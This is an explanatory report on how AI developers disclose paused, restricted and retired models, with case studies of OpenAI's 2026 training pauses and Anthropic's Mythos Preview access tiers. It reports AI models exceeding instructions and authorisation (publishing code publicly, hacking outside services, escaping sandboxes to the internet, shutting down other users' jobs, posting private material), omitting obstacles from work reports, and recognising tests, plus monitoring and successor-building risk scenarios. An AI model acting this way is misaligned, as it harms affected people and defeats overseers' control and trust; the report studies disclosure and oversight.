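# Disclosing the status of paused, restricted and withdrawn AI models

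## What "paused", "restricted" and "retired" can mean for an AI model

In a status disclosure, a developer states whether an AI model is in training, in use, paused, restricted, suspended or retired, and who can use it. In 2025 and 2026, developers stopped training runs, held back finished models, released others only to selected users and withdrew older ones from sale. The status terms they use have no agreed meaning, and a model that its developer calls paused or retired may still be running.

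An AI model is a file of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most users never have the weights and instead send requests to the developer's computers, either through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests.

### From training to retirement

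An invented model, Heron, can illustrate the stages a model may go through. Its developer starts with pretraining, which adjusts Heron's weights over weeks or months until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, Heron then attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. In evaluation, staff and sometimes outside testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour. In internal deployment, the company's staff and systems use Heron. A restricted release opens it to selected outsiders, or opens it widely with some capabilities switched off for most users. A general release makes it available to any customer who accepts the terms. Retirement is the planned end of access through a given product or programming interface.

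The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, the initial stage of training. A company that halts pretraining of its next model may therefore still be improving its current one. Halting reinforcement learning, one of these later techniques, stops a substantial part of development. The report also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

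The stages also overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's researchers using its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic opened the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, and staff used the model widely while development continued. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

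### The separate parts of a model's status

An AI model's status has at least five parts: whether training continues, whether the model runs, who can use it, with which safeguards, and whether the company keeps the weights. Suppose that on 3 March a developer stops reinforcement learning on its model Heron after a worrying test and announces that it has "paused" Heron. The same day, it "retires" an older model, Wren, from its chat product.

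| Part of status | Heron, "paused" | Wren, "retired" |
|---|---|---|
| Does training continue? | No, it stopped on 3 March | No, it ended long before |
| Does the model run? | Yes, on the company's servers | Yes, on the company's servers |
| Who can use it? | 400 engineers and an automated code reviewer | Any programmer with an API account |
| With which safeguards? | Few: the staff version rarely refuses a request | The full public set |
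| Does the company keep the weights? | Yes | Yes |

Both announcements are accurate, but both models were still running. Only the last row constrains the others, since nobody can run a model or train it further without its weights. Deletion appears to be rare, and Anthropic has pledged to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide whether every copy is deleted. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, once a model is openly released, the original developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that other people build.

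GPT-4o is a real counterpart to Wren. In a post of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February and leave the API unchanged for the time being. On 14 October it notified programmers using two dated versions of GPT-4o that those versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after chat users lost the model. Some months before the January post, VentureBeat had reported that one variant, chatgpt-4o-latest, would be removed from the API on 16 February 2026. At that point OpenAI had not set a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

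OpenAI's formal terms don't always make clear whether a model is still available. In its documentation for programmers, OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" when it has announced the model's retirement but customers can still use it. On a help page for ChatGPT users, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it uses the same word for models that those users can no longer access. "Shutdown" means only that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, and some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity afterwards.

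Anthropic's definition of "retired" also doesn't fit every model it has retired. Its *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. Yet Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, remained available to all paying subscribers of its chat product and, by request, on the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reasonably describes the model as "formally retired", but a customer who knew only the definition would have wrongly concluded that it was unavailable. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for Claude models on platforms they operate, so one model can have different statuses on different platforms on the same day.

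Both companies' lists begin with "active", the state of a model already on sale. They have no term for a model that only staff use, or for one whose training has stopped. This is understandable, since the lists exist to help customers move their software in time, but it leaves "paused" undefined.

Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, calls a model "restricted" if people can reach it only through a controlled API or hosted product. This definition is too broad to be informative, since it would cover ChatGPT in normal use. In a narrower sense, a restricted release limits who can use the model or which capabilities are available. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, a security model, only to organisations it has separately approved.

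### Weights, versions, derivatives and names

An announcement about "Heron" could refer to several things. Developers save copies during training, each with different weights, so stopping a run leaves the latest copy intact and usable. They also make new versions by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples, or by distilling it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. The company can also attach the product name to another model at any time.

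OpenAI routinely changes which model an API name points to. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name chat-latest points to whatever model paying ChatGPT users currently get, and the company moved it to a new saved version on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. The name gpt-5.6 routes requests to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A programmer who writes "chat-latest" into an application may therefore be using a different model in December than in September without having changed any code.

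Customers are sometimes unsure which model names a shutdown covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer who had received a shutdown notice for gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 asked whether the general name gpt-5-mini would keep working. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026, a day later than the date in the customer's notice. This was an easy case because there was a public list and the company wanted its customers to understand.

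Models derived from other models are harder to track. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the fine-tuned versions that customers have built from it on OpenAI's platform shut down too. A company may have no such rule for the models it uses internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that employees fine-tune base models and that colleagues then reuse variants nobody has properly tracked or checked. Heron's developer could therefore truthfully say that it had switched off Heron while a distilled version was still writing code.

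### Why people outside the company need to know

A developer's most capable model is usually available inside the company before anyone outside can use it. GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its public release. Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety research organisation Apollo Research, expect companies to hold back more models, and for longer. A model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers may be worth more to its developer used internally than sold, and not releasing it also keeps it from competitors.

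The version of a model that staff use often differs from the one customers later receive. Researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones that the public version would refuse. An internal model can also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has. Stix and colleagues sort these into reading (the company's code, its algorithmic secrets, even the workings of its oversight systems), writing (the code that trains the next model) and executing (committing that code, changing datasets, directing other AI systems). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives decent reasons for looser internal rules: the users are employees, the company controls the environment, and safeguards reduce performance. But an employee who can rewrite a model's standing instructions can also make it do harm, deliberately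 or through carelessness.

Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, a model that covertly pursues goals its developers never intended helps to build its successor. The successor takes over more of the research, and the cycle repeats until the work arrives faster than people can check it. In the second, a small group with sole access to a very capable model gains economic or political power without outsiders seeing it. Limiting access to a few trusted people reduces opportunities for misuse, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a problem.

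In April 2025, little of this rested on evidence. Stix and colleagues called their comparison of internal and public systems speculative and said that no public evidence existed on the permissions companies actually grant. Companies' use of their strongest models on their own research has since become well documented. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluation organisation access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how staff used and monitored AI. Whether the practice leads to either scenario is still an open question.

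Outsiders can't easily determine on their own how a company is using a model internally. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use generates none of this scrutiny, so information gets out only when the company chooses to release it. They add that internal choices, such as which model staff use, shape later products. A pause in Heron's training, however sincere, therefore leaves one of the main risks in place if the 400 engineers still use Heron to write its successor's training code.

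### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper define it similarly. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that performs privileged tasks inside the developer, whether or not customers can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operations, such as AI research, machine learning engineering, safety research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure.

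Heron stops meeting the exclusive definition on the day of its general release, even if the same engineers go on using it for the same work. On a strict reading, giving a single partner firm access would be enough to exclude it. This result is odd, and it fits poorly with Kwon and Casper's own opening example, in which Claude Code, a tool that Anthropic sells to the public, works on Anthropic's private codebase. One possible reply is that the definition covers systems, and for Stix and colleagues a system includes the prompts and databases around the weights. On that view, Heron connected to the company's servers is a different system from Heron in the chat product, and it still meets the definition because only staff can use it. But every statement about "Heron" must then specify the system as well as the model.

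The privileged-task definition also has gaps. It excludes an unreleased model that moderates users' posts, analyses their behaviour or plans business strategy, though Kwon and Casper treat such uses as high-stakes. A finished model in storage falls outside both definitions, though a thief could still steal it. Charnock and colleagues prefer the term "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use, and regard their risks as related but distinct. They also argue that a model reserved for staff is very likely to end up being used for privileged tasks anyway. That seems right for a leading general-purpose model but less certain for a specialised one.

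The simplest way to track a model's status is to count any use by the developer's own staff and systems as internal deployment, and to state separately whether outsiders have access and what work the model does.

### The questions a status disclosure must answer

A useful announcement about Heron would let a stranger answer these:

- Which model? The answer should identify the saved version as well as the product name, and make clear whether the statement covers derivatives.
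- Which activity? Stopping training is compatible with continued evaluation, internal use and sale.
- Since when? This takes two dates, the day the status changed and the day the company made the change public. If Heron's training had stopped on 3 March and the announcement had come on 20 March, outsiders would have had the wrong picture for 17 days.
- Who still has access? Automated systems inside the company belong in the answer along with staff, partner firms and governments.
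- Why? A failed safety test, a shortage of hardware and a change of commercial plan can each stop a training run, and only the first tells outsiders much about danger.
- What would change the status? It might be a date, a test result or the decision of a named body. Without any of these, nobody outside can tell a pause from a cancellation.

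## Pauses and cancelled releases in 2026: what the companies said and when

OpenAI disclosed most of the pauses that became public in 2026. This doesn't show that its models misbehaved more than its competitors' did, because pauses that companies kept quiet aren't counted. OpenAI's posts are fairly frank about what went wrong and what kind of work stopped. They are less informative about dates, and least informative about who could still use the models during the pauses.

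### The long-horizon model

The earliest of these pauses became public on 20 July, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It involved an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI did not name the model but identified it as the one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, a result the company had announced about two months earlier.

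OpenAI paused internal access to the model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. Staff had been using it on a limited, monitored basis. The company then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

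In this case, staff lost access while training continued, the reverse of the hypothetical Heron's pause. Because of the extra training, the version staff got back probably had different weights from the one they lost. OpenAI wrote of restoring access to "models with long-horizon capabilities", so it may have restored more than one model.

The public first learned of this pause on 20 July, when, according to OpenAI, staff had already been using the model again for "several weeks". If "several" means at least three, they had resumed using it at least 21 days earlier. The company didn't say when the pause began or ended, or how many people had access before or after it.

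In one of the failures, the model submitted a proposed change to a public code repository during a benchmark test, although its instructions were to report the results only inside the company. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and went on to use it. Outsiders could therefore examine the model's work without knowing that OpenAI had withdrawn staff access to it.

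OpenAI deserves some credit for describing particular failures in detail, including ones that its new safeguards had missed. A company worried only about its image would have left those out. Adding two dates would have taken very little effort.

### The stops after the Hugging Face incident

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models under test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that are easy to confuse. It described them on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

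Immediately after the incident, the company restricted inference (running a trained model to produce output). In its research clusters, it paused every frontier model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", and staff then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". During that time it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI didn't say whether it also stopped training models it didn't intend to deploy.

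OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. On 18 August the run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead to test the safeguards. It restarted on 28 August, which OpenAI first made public in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at that date.

OpenAI published no start or end date for the two-week stop. The company wrote about it in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August. The closest thing to a start date is in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If the stop began that day, it ended on 3 August, and the public would have heard of it 29 days after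 it began and 15 days after it ended.

On 20 July, OpenAI also published its account of the long-horizon model's safe return. It didn't mention the compromised infrastructure in the post, though it may not yet have known about it when writing.

It is also hard to tell how many large runs OpenAI held back. In its August post, the company wrote of a single "largest planned" run, but Fortune quoted it as saying "runs". On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had held back "certain larger" runs for future versions of Astra, its next flagship model, and then announced the restart of one. It isn't clear whether there were others or, if so, whether they had also restarted. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, since OpenAI first called it "planned" and later said it had "restarted" it.

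News reports sometimes made the pause sound larger than it was. An Associated Press article, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), later said that OpenAI had "halted development of its models". OpenAI wrote in a September post about its research that the pause "did not halt all research", which fits better with the details it had given in August.

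The largest omission is whether OpenAI's engineers lost access to its internal coding agents during any of the stops. Engineers use these agents to write code, and the company mentioned in August that it monitored them. The restriction on inference covered runs in research clusters, which may or may not have included engineers' coding tools. OpenAI therefore hasn't made public whether engineers kept the agents in July and August, which is the question that matters most for the risk of models helping to build their successors.

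OpenAI was more open about its own failings. It admitted that before the incident its monitoring had not covered all training and inference with tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It estimated that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. It also described a rule that should now make smaller pauses routine. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI hasn't said that it will publish these pauses. It would be unreasonable to expect a press release for each one, but a count would be informative.

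OpenAI wrote in its September post that it believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, the incident resulted from running models internally without those safeguards, which helps to explain why stopping internal work mattered.

### Astra's paused workloads

OpenAI was fastest to disclose the pause of work on Astra. Its staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in the model, and the company published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. "Critical" is a grade in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. A model is rated "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity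 in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

(In its later post of 18 August the company dated the finding to 7 August. The difference is one day and changes nothing, but it shows how loosely even a careful account can treat dates.)

OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest under new monitoring. It gave no figures, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a tenth of the work had stopped or nearly all of it. On 18 August OpenAI added that "some" Astra training and evaluation met the requirements and that "a significant number" of workloads were still on hold. Safety and alignment research would move to the new environments first. This order is sensible, and publishing it was useful because it indicates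 which work on a dangerous model was likely to resume first.

OpenAI's announcement also didn't mention Astra's release date. That information came from a White House official, who told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials were therefore told more about the model's status than the public was. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cybersecurity.

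OpenAI's 7 August announcement of the Astra pause also omitted an earlier stop to some of the model's training. On 1 September OpenAI mentioned that the two-week stop after the Hugging Face incident had included "certain training for Astra". That stop had begun by 4 August at the latest, so when OpenAI announced the Astra pause, some of the model's training either was already stopped for another reason or had only just resumed. The announcement mentioned Hugging Face only to say that Astra had not been involved in the attack. Readers would reasonably have concluded that work on Astra had been running normally until that week.

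The reason for the pause became less clear over the following weeks. OpenAI had originally cited Astra's capabilities, saying the model might be too good at hacking. After the 18 August announcement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted this to mean that Astra itself was showing signs of misalignment, meaning that it pursued things its developers didn't intend. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

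OpenAI had some evidence for that description. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. The result counts against Axios' reading, but not decisively. OpenAI ran the test itself, on a version of Astra that may have had more alignment training than the one staff were using in early August. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Astra as already highly aware of when it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

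By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It planned to release the model soon, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The company did not say when the last of the paused Astra work resumed.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the pause (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The written policy no longer described everything OpenAI was doing, so anyone who wanted to know the conditions for continuing Astra work had to rely on the company's posts.

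### The stop of 20 September and its quiet end

On 20 September an AI agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet despite safeguards meant to prevent it. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. This is the broadest pause that a company described in 2026, because it covered testing and internal use as well as training.

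OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring in that training run had correctly penalised the behaviour. News reports call it only a "research model". No public evidence connects it with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved eight days later. What happened to the research model's weights is also unknown.

The pause became public on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident. The timing caused some confusion about the reason, because a few hours earlier OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The Associated Press presented the pause as a response to those incidents, but the passages that IANS quoted from OpenAI's report point to the incident of 20 September. OpenAI wrote that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the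 live internet, and that the incident had shown a gap in the controls. The government-site incidents may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the report gives the better account of the cause.

Some later articles give a different date for the trigger. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September and attributes the date to OpenAI's blog post. This is almost certainly an error, perhaps a dropped zero, because OpenAI's report gave 20 September. The company resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, as ANI, an Indian news agency, quoted it in October. That also puts the start of the pause at 20 September.

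The figure of 11 days is a little too high, however, because it counts from the day OpenAI stopped the affected run. The company decided only "subsequently" to stop everything else. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI made that decision within hours of the disclosure on 25 September, which would mean the wider pause lasted about 6 days. But the agency may have confused the decision with its announcement, in which case the wider pause could have begun earlier. The safest estimate is between 6 and 11 days.

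OpenAI said in advance what would end the pause, and its condition for restarting was clearer than in any other pause announcement of 2026. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). The Los Angeles Times reported a looser condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The newspaper also reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

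OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October and disclosed this 22 days later, in a post of 23 October, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have announced the restart earlier, and the news agencies treated it as new on 23 October. The post came 28 days after OpenAI announced the pause. For the last 22 of those days, anyone who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that its most capable models were still idle.

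There was one good reason to wait. During the red-teaming, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, so publishing the details before new versions of Brotli were ready would have put those systems at risk. But OpenAI could have withheld the technical findings and still said in one sentence that training had resumed, which would not have helped an attacker.

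It is harder to judge from outside whether the company had met its own condition by 1 October. It reported that its agents had found ways out of the restricted environments, that it had closed them, and that no easy route to the internet remained that would also escape its monitors. It also cut off internet access for frontier training. The account is fairly detailed, but it all comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October, but they had not verified the fixes to the weaknesses they had found.

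OpenAI's wording also leaves the scope of the pause uncertain. The company never listed which models counted as "most capable". Its September statement could have covered customers' use of a released model with tools, but in October it wrote of "internal inference". It had probably meant internal use from the start, but customers, competitors and regulators couldn't have been sure of that from the September statement.

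### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back, cancelled or scrapped

On 28 September, while the wider pause was still in force, the public learned that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its flagship model. News organisations used verbs with quite different implications:

- CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) used "holds off" in its headline, which suggests that the model might still come out, and wrote that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" it.
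- Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, wrote for the technology site Engadget that OpenAI had "scrapped" the release, citing The New York Times.
- Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published on 17 November, used both "scrapped" and "held back".

OpenAI's wording was milder than Moon's headline, which used the phrase "deceptive behavior". OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. "Deceptive behavior" could describe misleading reports, but it is stronger than anything in these statements, because a model can leave out a failed step without intending to mislead.

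None of the verbs describes the model's status inside the company. "Scrapped" suggests that OpenAI discarded the model, but Bloomberg used the word only for an update that never reached customers. It is unclear whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, whether OpenAI trained it further, and whether its successor was built from the same base model. If GPT-6.1 counted among the "most capable" models, staff could not have used it with tools on 28 September. They could have done so again from 1 October, and no public statement rules this out.

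The date of the decision is also missing, so the public cannot work out how long the company had known about the cancelled release before the news came out.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1 and 47 days after training had resumed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the new frontier model for the hardest projects. In September, nobody outside OpenAI had grounds to choose between "delayed" and "scrapped" to describe the planned release of 6.1. In hindsight, "scrapped" was a fair word, since 6.2 took its place.

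According to a system card passage quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new model may well be much better than 6.1 in this respect, and OpenAI may have judged the remaining fault acceptable. Without published results for 6.1 or a stated threshold, outsiders can't check whether the model improved or OpenAI changed "the bar".

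OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI had been using the models internally under controls similar to those for outside users. This information is missing for GPT-6.1 because developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so cancelling a release removes the usual occasion for describing how staff use it. As a result, a model with problems serious enough to stop its release can end up with less public documentation than one that was released.

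In the card, OpenAI also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. This wording leaves open the possibility that an unreleased model met the threshold earlier. The shelved GPT-6.1 may be that model, though this is speculation, and OpenAI could resolve the question with one sentence about it.

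### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic took a different position, saying on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios noted that their disagreement could lead them to release models on different schedules. An announcement about a pause could therefore matter to investors as well as to people concerned with safety.

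However, Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and had also paused some training environments. The halt in evaluations had lasted 39 days by then, and 22 days when the company said that no pause was required. The two statements are consistent, because halting one type of evaluation is much narrower than pausing a model, and a company can reasonably do the first without needing to do the second. But people following the August debate would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything, when both companies had.

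Meta delayed the release of a Muse model in 2026. The delay alone doesn't show whether training stopped or whether employees kept using the model, so it isn't in the table below, which covers stops and cancellations at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How long the public waited

The public learned of two of OpenAI's pauses, the Astra pause and the one in September, within days. Both were still in force when the company announced them, so outsiders could ask questions while the answers still mattered. OpenAI reported one restart after 4 days and another after 22, but it has given no restart date for Astra's paused work or for the smaller experimental runs.

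Companies have more reason to announce a pause, which shows caution, than a restart, which invites people to ask whether the problem is really solved. Outsiders need the restart date as much as the pause date, because the announcement of a pause is no longer true once work resumes.

In the table, delays run from the event to the day on which the company made it public.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
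|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Staff use | Further training | No dates; access back "several weeks" before 20 July | 20 July | Unknown, but after the restart |
| OpenAI, research clusters | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Limited code execution, "fairly quickly" | Immediately after the July incident | 18 August | About 29 days, if it began on 20 July |
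| OpenAI, deployment-focused training | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some other research | Two weeks, from 4 August at the latest | 18 August | At least 14 days from the start |
| OpenAI, largest planned training run | That run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Start unknown; restarted 28 August | Hold: 18 August; restart: 1 September | Restart: 4 days |
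| OpenAI, Astra | Work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard | From 7 August; no end date | 7 August | None; one day after the finding |
| OpenAI, run of 20 September | Training of one research model, for good | Unknown | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| OpenAI, wider September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work outside that description | Between 20 and 25 September, until 1 October | Stop: 25 September; restart: 23 October | Stop: up to 5 days; restart: 22 days |
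| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned public release | Internal use unclear | Date of decision unknown | 28 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and some training environments | Work on its most capable models, with no general pause | Evaluations from 23 July | 31 August | 39 days for the evaluations |

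## Models open only to staff, chosen partners or governments

Developers usually divide the users of a restricted model into access tiers, which are groups with the same permissions and safeguards. Outsiders learn little from hearing that a model is "restricted" unless they also know which tiers can use it. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first let a small group of staff try in February 2026. By June, Anthropic was extending access to about 200 outside organisations, but never to the general public.

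### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic had normally let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because Mythos Preview showed early signs of unusual capability, the company kept it out of internal tools such as Claude Code, where a model can act on its own, for 24 hours and let only a small testing group use it. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real requests from internal coding agents and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

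The check missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. One version, asked to stop a single evaluation job, shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. Another posted an employee's internal technical material on a public web page, against the employee's wishes. Anthropic says the check missed such behaviour partly because a small test group can't give a model the variety of work that a whole company gives it. A narrow first tier limits the harm a model can do during testing, but it also makes that harm harder to discover. Anthropic still thought the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it, which seems right, provided nobody treats a day of testing as enough to show that a model is safe.

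Some internal versions lacked the usual refusals. During training, Anthropic had a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards, which it used in some of its tests of dangerous capabilities because refusals hide how much a model knows. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report the number of people in each access tier in a confidential annex, to help regulators judge the risk from insiders.

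Anthropic still controlled staff access loosely in some respects months later. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company wrote that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that they could still do so.

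### The partners in Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, but some people outside the company had access before the announcement. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the partner programme, says that many partners had already been using the model for "several weeks". If that means at least three, the first partners had it by 17 March, halfway through those 42 days. Some outside pilot users also received the earlier versions, which caused the most serious incidents inside the company.

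The programme exists because Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wanted organisations that maintain important software to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, again without names, so outsiders could identify roughly one partner in eighteen.

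The number of organisations with access is also a poor guide to how many people can use a model, since a bank might give access to five security engineers or five hundred. Anthropic promised usage credits worth up to $100 million, which at least indicates that it expected heavy use.

The company was more open about how it chose partners. It chose the June group because a successful attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Maintainers of open-source software could apply, but some organisations had to wait for an invitation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS account teams would contact organisations on an initial allow-list.

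Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use for three kinds of activity: those almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those sometimes legitimate but very dangerous, such as developing an exploit; and those usually legitimate, such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of these automatically, to avoid obstructing defenders. It planned to block the first kind and most of the second in a general release. The main safeguard against misuse was the choice of partners, which makes the unpublished part of the partner list more important.

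Anthropic did not explain in either announcement what would cause a partner to lose access. Readers can't infer this from its general safety policy, because the company stated in the system card that the policy had not required it to restrict the model. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview and could also choose to change the terms.

### Evaluators, governments and vetted customers

For the Mythos models as a group, Anthropic's disclosures by tier look like this:

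| Tier | Numbers | Selection | Safeguards | Known interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | A "small testing group" at first | By Anthropic | None in some test versions | None known |
| All staff | "Widespread" internal use | By employment | Monitoring, much of it after the fact | A 24-hour delay before first use |
| Evaluators | A few named organisations and some unnamed ones | By Anthropic | Reduced or absent in some versions | Halt to external cyber evaluations on 23 July |
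| Partner firms | About 50 in April, with about 150 more from June | By the harm an attack on them could do | Monitoring without automatic blocks | Suspension of Mythos 5 by US government order |
| Government bodies | One named tester, others unnamed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Vetted customers | Open to applications | By a verification programme | Fewer automatic blocks | Unclear |

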